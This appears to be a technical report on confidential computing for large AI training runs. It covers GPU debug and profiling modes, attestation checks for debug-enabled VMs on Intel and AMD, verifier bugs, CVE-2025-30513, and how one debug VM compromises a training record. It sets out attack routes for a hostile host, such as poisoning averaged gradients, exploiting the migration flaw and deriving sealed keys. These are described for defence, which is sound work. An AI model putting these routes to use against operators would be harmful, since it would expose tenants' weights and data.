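Performance counters are hardware registers that count events on the chip, such as memory accesses or the cycles in which a unit was busy. They contain no data from the program, but as Nertney notes, someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing, which makes them a side channel. In a training job, each layer of the model produces its own burst of computation and memory traffic, so a host that sampled the counters often enough might estimate the number of layers, the batch size, or when the job saves a checkpoint. Turning the counters off closes this channel but also prevents the developer from using them.

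The white paper describes developer tools mode as opening the counters "for developer use", but doesn't specify whether the host can read them too.

Some side channels remain even with confidential computing on. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers between the processor and the GPU's system processor, which handles much of the GPU's management. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer on the host could learn something about their size. The driver also leaves the headers of its encrypted commands in plaintext. One header field gives the number of elements in a message, and when that number is above one, it identifies the type of command with high accuracy. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences. Working performance counters would give an observer much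 more detailed information than these leaks do.

### What developers lose without the mode

Nsight Systems, or nsys, is NVIDIA's main tool for tracing a program. It shows on a timeline when the processor launches work on the GPU, when data moves between them and when either is idle. An engineer might use it to find that the GPUs spend a fifth of each step waiting for data. Nsight Systems doesn't run when the protected mode is on.

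Profiling the same program with protection off would give misleading timings, because encryption affects them. With its early software, NVIDIA measured transfers between the processor and an H100 in the on mode at roughly 4 GB per second, limited by how fast the processor could encrypt. If the 840 GB checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is spread over 128 GPUs, each GPU holds about 6.6 GB, which takes 1.6 seconds to copy out at that speed. An unprotected GPU would finish the copy much sooner, so its timeline would not show the delay. Developer tools mode is meant to show such delays, and it can because the driver still encrypts its transfers.

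In release notes from February 2024, NVIDIA (2024) limited developer tools mode to profiling. It supported CUDA tracing in nsys, the programming interface that other profilers build on (CUPTI), and GPU crash dumps. NVIDIA listed cuda-gdb, a debugger that lets engineers stop a GPU program at a breakpoint and inspect its variables, as unsupported. The notes don't specify whether crash dumps also work in the on mode, which would matter a great deal for a job that fails after three weeks.

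Simple timing code is also unreliable. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, lets a program place markers before and after an operation and measure the time between them. NVIDIA's operations guide rates this function "Inaccurate. Not recommended" for both single-GPU protection and Protected PCIe. Many teams build their own timing into their training code, and they could get wrong numbers without any warning.

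### The flag that sets itself

In the on mode, NVIDIA's driver blocks all workloads on a protected GPU until software in the VM sets the GPU-Ready bit. NVIDIA's attestation software normally does this after checking the GPU's report, but a user can also set the bit by hand.

In developer tools mode, the bit is already set when the GPU starts. NVIDIA listed this as a known issue in its February 2024 notes and still listed it in its August 2025 notes (NVIDIA, 2025). The suggested workaround is to attest the GPU before using it. The GPU's report identifies the mode, and attestation fails.

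A training job can still start on such a GPU if nobody runs the check:

1. The host sets the GPU to developer tools mode, or an earlier session leaves it there, and the host assigns it to a confidential VM.
2. The VM starts with its own debug setting off. Its attestation report is clean, because the processor doesn't measure the GPU.
3. NVIDIA's driver loads, agrees on session keys with the GPU and uses the encrypted path, as it would in the on mode.
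4. The training program asks for the GPU. The ready bit is set, so the driver accepts the work.

No step in this sequence produces an error. In the on mode, a team that forgot to attest its GPUs would find out quickly, because the driver would reject its first piece of work while the ready bit was unset. Developer tools mode removes this reminder in the one case where attestation would have failed.

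The danger is probably greatest after a restart. Suppose a training run attests every GPU on the first day, and a server fails in the second week. The scheduler replaces it with a spare that an engineer left in developer tools mode after profiling. If the restart script skips attestation, the spare joins the run in that mode and the job continues normally. A key server would stop the spare if it required valid reports from both the GPU and the VM before releasing the checkpoint key, but not if it checked only the VM's report.

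The ready bit doesn't prove much in the on mode either. Google Cloud tells its customers to run a one-line command after each reboot to set the GPU to the ready state, and a startup script can run it whether or not anything has checked the GPU's report. The bit shows only that some software in the VM set it, although NVIDIA's operations guide describes the state as a record of whether the infrastructure has passed attestation. If someone sets the bit back to 0 after attestation, the driver fails to load until the user resets the whole VM.

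Kubernetes clusters have a label, cc.ready.state, that is easy to confuse with the bit. The cluster software sets it to true whenever the GPU's mode is "on" or "Protected PCIe". The label reflects the mode that the host applied and does not depend on attestation.

### Protected PCIe and the limits for training

Developer tools mode is little use for a large training job on Hopper GPUs, because it applies to one GPU at a time. The 2023 white paper promised all three modes for every arrangement, including VMs with several GPUs, but the software NVIDIA shipped is more restrictive. According to the August 2025 notes, a VM in the ordinary protected mode can have only one GPU, and operations between GPUs don't work.

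A VM with eight Hopper GPUs needs Protected PCIe, and NVIDIA doesn't support Nsight or its other developer tools in that mode.

| Mode (Hopper) | Traffic between processor and GPU | Host access to GPU memory | Counters | Nsight profiling | GPUs per VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Plaintext | Open | On | Yes | One or more |
| On | Encrypted | Blocked | Off | No | One |
| Developer tools | Same path as in the on mode | Descriptions conflict | On | Yes | One |
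| Protected PCIe | Encrypted | Blocked | Not documented | No | Eight |

An engineer can profile a single protected GPU but not the communication among eight of them. A single-GPU profile can show slow data loading or an inefficient layer, but it misses many of the worst problems in large jobs, such as one slow GPU delaying the rest, because these appear only when GPUs exchange data.

Protected PCIe can also crash an application when it runs out of the numbers it needs for encryption. Each encrypted transfer between the processor and the GPU uses up a number that the system must never repeat with the same key, and transfers fail when none are left. Hopper's single-GPU mode can replace its keys before this happens, but Protected PCIe can't, so NVIDIA advises restarting the VM. An engineer investigating such a crash in a long run would have no Nsight trace.

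A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, says the mode explicitly trades security for performance by leaving the links between GPUs unencrypted. It argues that an attacker would need rare equipment to decode NVLink signals and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which could disturb the signals enough for the user to notice. This argument may be reasonable for a guarded data center, but it relies on trusting the operator, which the tenant is trying to avoid.

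### Blackwell and newer systems

In August 2025, NVIDIA supported protection on Blackwell GPUs only one at a time, and Protected PCIe didn't work on them. NVIDIA added multi-GPU support in 2026. The *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers architecture, a tested design for running protected workloads in Kubernetes, include B200 servers that give several GPUs to one VM. Because Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, the VM doesn't have to trust the switches, and the administrator just uses the on mode.

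Neither the 2026 release notes nor the Kubernetes guide describes a way to profile such a system. The guide lists the modes on, off and Protected PCIe, and doesn't mention developer tools mode. Blackwell hardware may still support developer tools mode, since administrators can also set modes with lower-level tools. But a team that follows NVIDIA's recommended design for containers has no documented way to select it, and NVIDIA hasn't said that Nsight would work across eight GPUs with encrypted links if the team did.

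The same design makes it harder to set aside one GPU for profiling. In the 2023 white paper, the hypervisor could set each GPU's mode separately, and the example server had both protected and unprotected GPUs. The 2026 architecture requires the operator to configure every GPU on a host for confidential computing. A VM that uses several GPUs must also receive all of the GPUs on the machine. An operator who wants to profile would probably have to take a whole server out of production.

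Some recent systems can't use these modes yet. According to NVIDIA's *Releases* page, the May 2026 version of its GPU administration tools rejects attempts to turn on confidential computing on the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPU. Engineers can run Nsight on these machines as usual, but the GPU has no protected mode to compare the results with.

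## How a verifier detects and rejects a debug-enabled machine

A debug VM's attestation report is as genuine as a production VM's, so the verifier's policy has to check the debug field and reject the machine if debug is enabled. The host can't hide the setting from a verifier that checks it.

### What the launch measurement covers

Some verifiers keep a list of approved image hashes and accept any machine whose launch measurement is on it. This check can't exclude a debug VM, because neither platform includes the debug setting in the launch measurement.

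On Intel machines, the hash covers page addresses and whichever page contents the host chooses to measure. Intel puts the attributes in a separate field of the report.

AMD's firmware updates its hash once for each 4 KB of memory. Leaving out two minor fields, the calculation is

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ hash of page contents ‖ page type ‖ permissions ‖ page address)

The guest policy isn't an input to the measurement. In AMD's report format, the policy starts at byte 8 and the measurement at byte 144, and the signature covers both.

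A team might test a new training image in a debug VM, then copy the launch measurement from that VM's report into its production policy. The measurement is correct for production, but the debug VM has the same one, so a key server that compares only measurements would release the checkpoint key to either VM.

### The checks in order

The verifier first checks the report's signature and the certificates behind it, because any field in an unverified report could be forged. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, recommends storing a known-good copy of AMD's root key with the verifier, since an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one during a download. The verifier should also check the manufacturer's list of revoked certificates. An AMD host can configure the firmware to leave reports unsigned, and the verifier must reject these reports, whose signature field contains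 only zeros. Even a valid signature can be trusted only if nobody has extracted the signing key through a physical attack, because whoever has that key can sign a report with any value in the debug field.

The verifier checks the firmware version next, since a flaw in old firmware may let the host get around the debug rules. Intel's report contains security version numbers for the processor and the TDX module. AMD's contains several version fields. The host can set one of them lower than the installed version, which helps during upgrades, but not higher, so a verifier can safely require a minimum.

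The verifier then reads the debug field, which is the lowest byte of the VM's attributes on Intel and bit 19 of the policy on AMD. On Intel machines, the verifier must also check whether the TDX module itself is a debug build. *global metadata* places that flag at bit 31 of the module's attributes.

Other settings, most importantly migration, can also weaken a VM that has debugging off. An AMD VM that can migrate may depend on a migration agent, a second confidential VM that handles its move. The VM's report identifies the agent, and AMD advises verifying the agent's own report too, because a malicious agent could expose the VM. Intel's equivalent is a field with a hash of any service VMs bound to the VM being verified.

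The measurements matter only after that, and the verifier needs the runtime values as well as the launch hash. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) gives an example. Dstack is open-source software from Phala Network for running containers in Intel confidential VMs, and its production image included an agent that let the host read files and run commands inside the VM. The agent started only if the host attached a particular device. The simplest way to attach one changed the runtime measurements, but the debug bit would have stayed off. Phala removed the agent from the base image.

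The verifier also checks the signature on each GPU's report, the firmware measurements and the mode. It has to confirm that the GPU belongs to this VM, because otherwise a host could pair the VM with a clean report from another GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues link the two by binding the GPU evidence into the VM's report.

The verifier checks freshness last, after ruling out debug mode, because the host of a debug VM can choose the 64 bytes that hold the verifier's challenge and the VM's public key. On AMD machines, the host can also request a report on a VM itself. The firmware fills the 64 bytes of that report with zeros and marks it as a host request. A verifier that skips the challenge check could accept this report even though the VM never requested it.

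If any check fails or any field is missing, the key server should release nothing. A job on 32,000 GPUs, with eight in each VM, would need 4,000 VM reports and 32,000 GPU reports before the first training step, and more after every restart that brings in a new VM. Software has to make these decisions, so a mistake in the policy affects every machine in the run.

### Worked values

An ordinary production VM on Intel has the attributes 0x10000000. The 1 is bit 28, SEPT_VE_DISABLE, which Linux requires in production. Turning on debugging sets bit 0, which gives 0x10000001.

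On AMD, the simplest production policy is 0x30000. Bit 17 must always be 1, and bit 16 allows two threads per processor core. Debugging adds bit 19, which is 0x80000, and the policy becomes 0xB0000. The verifier can isolate each field with a bitwise AND:

Intel: attributes AND 0xFF must equal 0
AMD: policy AND 0x80000 must equal 0

The results are 0 and 1 for the two Intel values, and 0 and 0x80000 for the two AMD values. For GPUs, NVIDIA's attestation service issues a token with a debug status claim called "dbgstat", and the verifier should require the value "disabled". A GPU in developer tools mode fails NVIDIA's attestation.

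The Intel test covers a whole byte because Intel (2023), in its manual for verifying these reports, requires every flag in the "TD Under Debug" group to be zero. A verifier could be looser and test only bit 0, or stricter and accept only one exact value. The three approaches give different results:

| Attributes | Setting | Test bit 0 only | Test the lowest byte | Require exactly 0x10000000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
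| 0x10000000 | Production | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0x10000001 | Debugging on | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 0x10000010 | Scheduling profile on (bit 4) | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 0x30000000 | Migration allowed (bit 29) | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 0x50000000 | Protection keys on (bit 30) | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The exact match is the safest check, but it also rejects the last VM, which differs only in a feature that helps software protect its own memory. A team that uses exact matching must update its policy whenever it changes such a feature. That seems a minor burden for a training run, where the operator can configure every machine identically.

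Blocking known bad values doesn't work as well. Linux doesn't require bit 28 to be set in a debug VM, so a debug VM can have the attributes 0x00000001, and a policy that rejects only 0x10000001 would accept it.

A verifier can also miss debug mode by reading bytes in the wrong order. The sample report in Phala's *Attestation Fields Reference* shows a production VM's attributes as 0000001000000000, with the lowest byte first, so the value is 0x10000000. With debugging on, the same VM would show 0100001000000000. A program that reads these strings as ordinary hexadecimal numbers looks for the debug bit in the last digit, which is 0 in both, and accepts both VMs. Engineers can catch this error by checking that the verifier rejects a real report from a debug VM that contains no secrets.

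### How attestation services present the setting

Many customers send the report to a service instead of parsing it themselves. The service checks the report and returns a signed token with a list of claims, and the key server applies its policy to those claims. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) names Intel's and Google's services as options but says that the customer must take responsibility for the decision to trust a machine.

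Microsoft's Azure Attestation reports AMD's debug bit as a true-or-false claim, x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable. The default policy for releasing keys to Azure's confidential VMs tests for an overall status, "azure-compliant-cvm", instead of this claim, so a tenant who uses it relies on Microsoft's definition of compliance. A tenant who wants an explicit debug test has to add it. Intel's Trust Authority has a similar claim, tdx_is_debuggable, for VMs that use Intel's TDX.

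The "dbgstat" claim is an attempt at a common format. The IETF's draft profile defines it as covering the debug facilities of a whole device or of one part, such as the JTAG hardware port, so it matters which part a claim describes. In Google's Confidential Space, a service that runs containers in confidential VMs, the claim describes the software image. Its value is "disabled-since-boot" for the production image and "enabled" for a debug image, which allows SSH logins even when the processor's own debug bit is off. In NVIDIA's token, the claim describes a GPU. A training job that uses both services would receive two claims with the same name and different meanings, and neither would replace the processor's debug bit.

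The debug status values are also easy to misread, because the general standard behind the draft allows a compact binary form in which 0 means "enabled" and 1 means "disabled", the reverse of Intel's and AMD's bits.

Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* has the user compare an Intel VM's attestation report with Google's signed endorsement of the VM's firmware. The tool prints nothing when the comparison succeeds, so the tutorial's command adds the message "Validation Succeeded!". A firmware match can't rule out debugging, but a user could easily take this message as approval of the whole machine. A key server therefore needs a separate rule for the VM's attributes.

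### Verifiers that left out part of the check

zkSecurity's audit of dstack found an incomplete debug check in dcap-qvl, the library that dstack uses to verify Intel reports. The library tested only bit 0 of the debug byte. zkSecurity rated the problem medium severity and noted that nobody could exploit it at the time, because Intel had reserved the other seven bits for future use. Phala changed the code to require that the whole byte be zero.

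That change soon had a practical effect because Intel's September 2025 specification assigns bits 4 and 6 to profiling features. A verifier that tests the whole byte rejects VMs with these features on, even if its developers don't know about them, while one that tests only bit 0 accepts them.

The audit also found that dcap-qvl didn't check for revoked certificates. By June 2025, Intel had already put certificates with compromised keys on its revocation list. Phala added the check.

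Google's library for the Go programming language leaves more to the caller. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev marks the expected attributes "Not checked if nil", meaning that the library skips this check if the caller supplies no value. The library also rejects attributes with bits that a valid VM should never set, but version 0.3.1, in Debian's *validate.go*, counts the debug bit as permitted. A program that used that version without stating the attributes it expected would probably have accepted a debug VM. It would have rejected a migratable VM, because that version does not count the migration bit as permitted.

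A library can reasonably behave this way, since developers need to verify debug VMs during testing. But a developer who sees a function called "validate" return no error may wrongly assume that it has applied a production policy.

Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) describes more serious failures, reported by the independent researcher Rahul Saxena in January 2026. In the worst, dcap-qvl didn't check that a report was signed by a quoting enclave that Intel had approved. An unapproved signer could presumably have put any value into the debug field, so even a correct check of that field couldn't have established that debug mode was off.

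In the second case, the verifier reported the machine's firmware status but didn't reject outdated or revoked versions. Phala has since made the rejection automatic and retired a result field called is_valid, which developers could mistake for approval of the whole machine. In the third case, a public status page displayed GPU evidence without verifying NVIDIA's certificates, and the platform didn't enforce a link between the GPU and the VM. Phala fixed the page, but in February 2026 it was still planning to add a startup check of the GPU's mode. Phala found no evidence that anyone had exploited these problems.

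In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a related medium-severity flaw in its Quote Verification Library. The library could return too little detail for customers to check a platform's security. A policy can't test a missing field, which is another reason to treat missing information as a failure.

These cases show that verifiers often omit checks, even in code written specifically to verify attestation reports. None involves a known theft of data through a debug VM.

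### CVE-2025-30513: a clean report that became false

Even a correct verifier relies on the debug setting staying the same after the report. In February 2026, Google and Intel disclosed a flaw in the TDX module, CVE-2025-30513, that let a host change the setting.

Google's engineers found CVE-2025-30513 while reviewing version 1.5 of the module, which added live migration, the ability to move a running VM to another machine. According to Swidowski and colleagues, migration and one other large feature added 34,862 lines of code. Intel's account of the review, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), reports that five months of joint work in 2025 led to five vulnerabilities being found, along with 35 other bugs, weaknesses and suggestions. Of the five vulnerabilities, only CVE-2025-30513 let a host fully compromise a VM.

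During a migration, the destination machine's TDX module receives the VM's settings before the VM's memory. The module checked that the VM was migratable and not debuggable as each setting arrived. But the import could pause partway, and the module didn't block another setup operation that also writes these attributes. It then completed the import without checking them again. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a value changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it.

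A hostile host could use the gap to make a production VM debuggable, perhaps weeks after the customer had attested it correctly and sent it confidential data. The host would then have the access described earlier for Intel's debug setting, including access to all private memory. The customer's stored report would still have a valid signature and a debug bit of 0.

Asking for a new report might not reveal the attack either. The altered copy's attributes would show debugging on, but the host could get the data without ever running that copy. The original VM could keep running with its attributes unchanged, so its new reports would also show debugging off.

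Intel (2026) scored the flaw 7.9 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard severity scale, and 8.4 under version 4.0, both of which count as high. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor. That requirement would make the flaw almost irrelevant on an ordinary server, but people use confidential VMs to protect against the hypervisor.

The affected and fixed versions of the module depend on the processor:

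| Module series | Affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5.20 and earlier | 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 onwards |
| 2.0 | 2.0.12 and earlier | 2.0.14 onwards |

Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state to the module that a VM enters as soon as an import begins. The module then refuses the ordinary setup operation. Customers received updated modules between September and December 2025, before the disclosure on February 10, 2026. Google reported no evidence of exploitation among its confidential VM customers.

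The flaw affects only VMs that allow migration. Swidowski and colleagues therefore advise customers, until the fix is fully deployed, to confirm in the attestation report that migration is off. This means rejecting the value 0x30000000 in the earlier table. Migration needs a bound service VM, so a verifier can also require the hash of bound service VMs to be zero, as dcap-qvl already did.

Refusing migratable VMs probably does little harm to a training job, since the job already saves checkpoints and can restart on another machine. A customer who needs migration should keep reviewing the migration policy after the update, because a careless policy could let a VM move from a patched machine to a vulnerable one.

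### Restoring trust after the fix

Installing the new module isn't enough for a remote verifier to know that the machine is safe. Intel handles this through trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. The TCB is the set of components that a customer has to trust. Intel raises the security version number of the repaired component and publishes signed reference data, after which the older version counts as out of date. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* stresses that all parties have to deploy the updates before verifiers can compare a machine's version with the reference data. Intel started TCB recovery for CVE-2025-30513 only after the public disclosure, so for a time a verifier that relied on the up-to-date status alone could have accepted a vulnerable module.

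The reference data also has to be recent. *Act now recent security changes to Intel remote attestation*, a post by the confidential computing vendor Fortanix, explains that verifiers previously had trouble telling versions of this data apart, so someone could supply an old version in which outdated firmware still looked current. Intel now publishes a list of numbers that identify each version, and a verifier should require a recent enough version.

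A verifier should base its decision on the overall status, not on the accompanying list of security advisories. Intel acknowledged in a forum post that its library may omit some advisories about the TDX module from the list, although the status is accurate. A policy that checks for a particular advisory could therefore miss an affected machine.

During a long training run, an operator can update the TDX module without stopping the VMs running on it. Intel's report therefore includes two version numbers, one for the module that was running when the VM was created and one for the current module.

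Suppose a VM started in October 2025 on module 1.5.20, and the operator installed 1.5.24 in December. In February the report would show 1.5.20 as the first number and 1.5.24 as the second. A verifier that reads only the second would accept a VM that ran for two months on the vulnerable module.

If the VM's report shows that migration was off, the host couldn't have used this flaw, and the run can continue. If migration was on, no later report can prove that the host didn't exploit the flaw during those two months. The cautious response is to assume the host copied the weights, data and keys, then start a new VM with new keys to protect later checkpoints.

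Repeating attestation during a run can find a replacement machine with the wrong settings, or firmware that has become outdated since the first check. But *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that a report can't reflect an exploit that happens after it. A key server can limit the damage by issuing short-lived keys and requiring a new report before it releases the next key.

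## What one debug session does to the record of a training run

A run that lasts weeks depends on attestation reports from many machines and on the checkpoints those machines pass to one another. One machine in debug mode can therefore undermine claims about other machines' work, including work done after the debug session ended.

### How the record links machines together

Call the time between two checkpoints an interval. For each interval, software in the confidential VMs can add an entry to the training record. Leaving out signatures, an entry might contain

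entryᵢ = hash(entryᵢ₋₁), hash(checkpointᵢ₋₁), hash(code), hash(dataᵢ), hash(checkpointᵢ), reportsᵢ

where reportsᵢ are the attestation reports of the VMs and GPUs that did the work. Each interval starts from the checkpoint that the previous one saved, so the same hash appears in both entries. A verifier can work back through the entries from the finished model, and Spoczynski and colleagues sped this up by having the verifier store a "last known good state" and check only what came after it.

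The hashes show that nobody changed a checkpoint after the software hashed it, but they are only as reliable as the VM that computed them. The host of a debug VM can change the weights in memory just before the software hashes them, or overwrite the hash itself, and all the entries would still match one another.

If the software signs entries with a key in the VM's memory, the host can also copy that key and sign false entries after the debug session. *Kettle* (2026), a system for proving how someone built software, needs no such key. It puts the hash of its record in the first 32 bytes of the attestation report's 64-byte field and a random number from the requester (a nonce) in the rest. The hardware's signature on the report then covers the record too. If a training job did the same, every entry would come with the debug setting of the VM that wrote it.

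### Why the engineer loses the evidence

If a job hangs in its second week, the engineer will want to know which instruction each process is waiting on and which transfers between GPUs never finished. That information is in the registers and memory of the running VMs. Because nobody can turn on the debug setting in a running VM, the engineer has to destroy the hung VM to get one that a host-side debugger can inspect. The new VM starts from the last checkpoint, and the fault may not happen again.

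If the key server's policy rejects debug VMs, the new VM can't decrypt the checkpoint, and someone has to make an exception before the VM can rejoin the run. The engineer could instead debug a separate copy of the job and leave the run alone.

### One debug VM in a 30-day run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 1,024 GPUs in 128 confidential VMs and saves a checkpoint every three hours. The run has 240 checkpoint intervals and uses 737,280 GPU-hours. Just after checkpoint 96, at the end of day 12, the job hangs. An engineer makes an exception, relaunches one VM in debug mode and restarts the job from checkpoint 96. The hang doesn't recur. Three hours later the job saves checkpoint 97, the engineer replaces the debug VM with a production one, and the run finishes on day 30.

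The run consists of 128 × 240 = 30,720 VM-intervals, and the debug VM did only one of them, about 0.003 percent of the work.

But the VMs don't work separately. In data-parallel training, which *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes as the most widely used way to spread training over GPUs, each GPU computes a gradient on its own data. The GPUs then combine their gradients and all apply the same update. Treating each VM as one worker, the combined gradient is

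ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₂₈) / 128

Averaging reduces an accidental error in one VM by a factor of 128, but a host that tampers on purpose can offset this by adding 128d to the debug VM's gradient, which shifts the average by d. Many jobs cap the size of the combined gradient, but a large false gradient would still determine most of its direction.

Assuming, for illustration, that each step takes ten seconds, the three hours of interval 97 contain 1,080 steps. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so with a learning rate of 0.0001 a host could move a weight by about 0.1 in total. Weights in many language models start out at around 0.02. A host could also do something less visible, such as replacing some training examples, and the gradients would look ordinary.

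Every production VM starts interval 98 from weights that the debug VM helped to compute. The integrity claim therefore fails for intervals 97 to 240, which make up 60 percent of the run, although the debug VM worked only in interval 97.

### What it costs to restore integrity

If the developer acts as soon as the debug session ends, it can discard checkpoint 97 and restart from checkpoint 96 with a production VM. This repeats at most three hours of work (3,072 GPU-hours, or 0.4 percent of the run). The developer also has to discard anything else the debug VM wrote to shared storage, such as preprocessed data or compiled programs, because a production VM that loads one of these files would depend on the debug VM again.

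If nobody notices the debug session until day 30, rolling back means repeating 144 intervals, or 442,368 GPU-hours. Replaying only interval 97 would take much less compute. Production VMs would start from checkpoint 96, process the same data and compare their result with the saved checkpoint 97. If the two match, the debug VM had no lasting effect on the weights, and the 143 intervals after interval 97 can be kept.

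This works only if the developer kept both checkpoints, the order of the data and the random seeds. The replay must also be exact, but GPUs can round differently when they add the same numbers in a different order. Liu and Sharma save each training step as a self-contained program so that it replays without side effects, and their tests included runs spread over several machines. Their random checks suit a run in which no particular steps are suspect. If a verifier replays each step with a probability of 1 percent, a single altered step goes unchecked 99 percent of the time. When the record identifies the debug interval, the verifier should replay all of it.

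The developer could also protect integrity during the session. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a design for training that limits what a model reveals about any one person's data. The design keeps the model and optimizer state in a protected CPU, lets unprotected GPUs compute the gradients, and recomputes a random sample of their work. A production VM could likewise recompute a debug VM's gradients before the other VMs use them. Recomputing all of them would take 8 GPUs three hours.

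| Response | GPU-hours | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute all the debug VM's gradients during interval 97 | 24 | A spare production VM and exact recomputation |
| Roll back at checkpoint 97 | Up to 3,072 | Noticing at once |
| Replay interval 97 on day 30 | 3,072 | Both checkpoints and an exact replay |
| Roll back on day 30 | 442,368 | Checkpoint 96 |

### What the host keeps after a rollback

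None of these responses restores secrecy. The developer can discard a checkpoint that the host may have altered, but it can't make the host delete a copy. After the rollback, the host may still have a model trained for 12 days, and the developer has no way to find out.

The share of the model that one VM exposes depends on how the job divides the model among VMs. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has 140 GB of weights. Suppose the host can also access the weights on the debug VM's GPUs.

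| How the job divides the model | What one VM handles |
|---|---|
| Full copy in every VM | All 140 GB |
| Each GPU stores a shard but gathers whole layers to compute (fully sharded data parallel) | All 140 GB, a layer at a time |
| Each layer split across 16 VMs | About 8.75 GB, a slice of every layer |
| Layers divided among 16 VMs | About 8.75 GB, a few complete layers |

Storing the model in shards doesn't protect it if the GPUs exchange the shards at every step. Splitting the computation across VMs helps only if each VM's key decrypts just that VM's part of a checkpoint. Even then, repeated debug sessions on different VMs would expose more of the model each time.

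The debug VM exposes far less of the training data. If the job reads each example once and divides the data evenly, the VM exposes 1/30,720 of the dataset during interval 97, unless it also holds a key to the rest.

The developer can still limit further losses by retiring every key that the debug VM held and encrypting later checkpoints with new ones. The host then can't follow the model from day 12 to day 30 by reading the disks, though it can still open older checkpoints encrypted with the retired keys. In the final record, the developer could truthfully claim integrity for the whole run, but would have to exclude the weights, data and keys that the debug VM could reach from the secrecy claim.

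### Replacement machines and repeated attestation

In the example, the engineer chose debug mode deliberately. A debug VM can also join by accident when a machine fails. According to Salpekar and colleagues, Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 128 servers would have about nine interruptions in 30 days, and each could bring in a new VM.

If the verifier attests machines only at the start, the record contains 128 clean reports from day 1 and nothing about the VM that joined on day 12. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes attesting a VM before sending it sensitive work. In a training run, replacement VMs have to be attested too.

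A key server can't enforce the rule alone. Many training programs start a new worker by copying the current weights from a running one, so a VM that never receives the checkpoint key could still get the weights over the network. The other 127 VMs should therefore check the new VM's attestation report themselves before exchanging anything with it.

Attesting again at every checkpoint adds little data. An AMD VM can request a report at any time, and each report is 1,184 bytes, so one from every VM at every checkpoint comes to about 36 MB over the run, not counting the GPUs. A running VM's debug setting shouldn't change, so the main benefit is detecting when a different VM has replaced it. AMD's reports make this easy because the firmware gives each VM a random report ID that lasts for the VM's lifetime. If the ID changes and the policy forbids migration, someone has relaunched the VM.

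Intel lists no such ID among the fields of its report. Software can make up for this by generating a key pair at startup and putting the public key in the 64-byte field of every report, because a relaunched VM would have a different key.

Reports at checkpoints can still miss a VM that joins after checkpoint 96 and leaves before checkpoint 97. To record such a VM, each production VM could extend a runtime measurement register with the hash of the report from every VM that joins. The host couldn't remove that entry later without relaunching the production VM too.

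### Keys sealed to a VM's configuration

Some jobs seal their keys so they don't have to contact a key server after every restart. The VM gets a key from the hardware that depends on the VM's configuration and uses it to encrypt the checkpoint key on disk. After a restart, a VM with the same configuration can derive the same key.

On AMD, "the same configuration" may not include the debug setting. The firmware mixes the guest policy into the derived key only if the VM sets bit 0 of the field that selects the key's inputs. If the job leaves this bit at 0, the host may be able to relaunch the same software with debugging allowed, let it derive the same key, and read the key from memory. If the job sets the bit, a debug VM gets a different key even if its own request leaves the bit at 0, because the selection field is itself always an input.

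An identity block can also protect the key. The firmware always mixes the owner's key from the block into the derived key, and it won't start a VM whose policy differs from the one signed in the block. But if the owner also signs a block that lets its own engineers debug, a VM launched with that block may derive the production key. Signing debug blocks with a different key prevents this only if the owner has no author key, an optional second key that vouches for block-signing keys. If there is an author key, the firmware mixes that in instead of the block-signing key.

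The root key for AMD's sealing keys can be a secret in the chip or, at some cloud providers, one that AMD issues to the provider. The provider's secret is not specific to one chip, so a host that uses it could probably repeat the attack on another of its machines.

Intel's newer TDX modules also offer sealing keys, which work only on the machine that made them. The VM chooses which attribute bits affect the key when it requests one, so its software should always include the DEBUG bit.

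Even a correctly sealed key lets a VM restart without contacting the verifier, so the verifier can't reject outdated firmware. A job can reduce this risk by using sealed keys only for quick restarts on the same machine and requiring a new report at the next checkpoint.

### Recording a debug interval

A later report can't reveal that an earlier VM was debuggable. The IETF's standard for attestation tokens includes the debug status "disabled since boot", but this covers only the current boot. In the example, the production VM that joined at checkpoint 97 could truthfully have this status. The training record therefore has to include the history, and an entry for interval 97 should contain:

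- the debug VM's own attestation report, with the debug setting on, and its GPUs' reports
- its report ID or startup key, and the steps at which it joined and left
- the hashes of checkpoints 96 and 97
- the parts of the model it handled, the data it read and the keys it received
- who approved the session, why, and which tools the engineer used
- what the developer did afterwards, such as a rollback or a change of keys

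The debug VM shouldn't write this entry, because the host could alter it. The key server can record which keys it released, and the production VMs can record when the debug VM joined and left.

After a rollback, the record should keep both the discarded and new versions of interval 97. The verifier can then confirm that the final model descends from the new version. The verifier can also see how often the developer rolled back, which matters if the developer might rerun an interval until the result suits them.

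The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data center hardware designs, requires a nonce and a debug status in its token format, so a verifier that uses the format can require both from every VM that joins.

### Whether a verifier should accept the interval

Some developers might argue that a short, logged debug interval is harmless because training already tolerates some wrong arithmetic. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware gives wrong results without an error, could affect Gemini training every one to two weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined machines flagged as unhealthy in a production fleet and found that the errors within one optimizer step were small compared with the true gradient. If a debugger only disturbed the timing of one VM, or an engineer changed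 a value by mistake, the run would probably recover.

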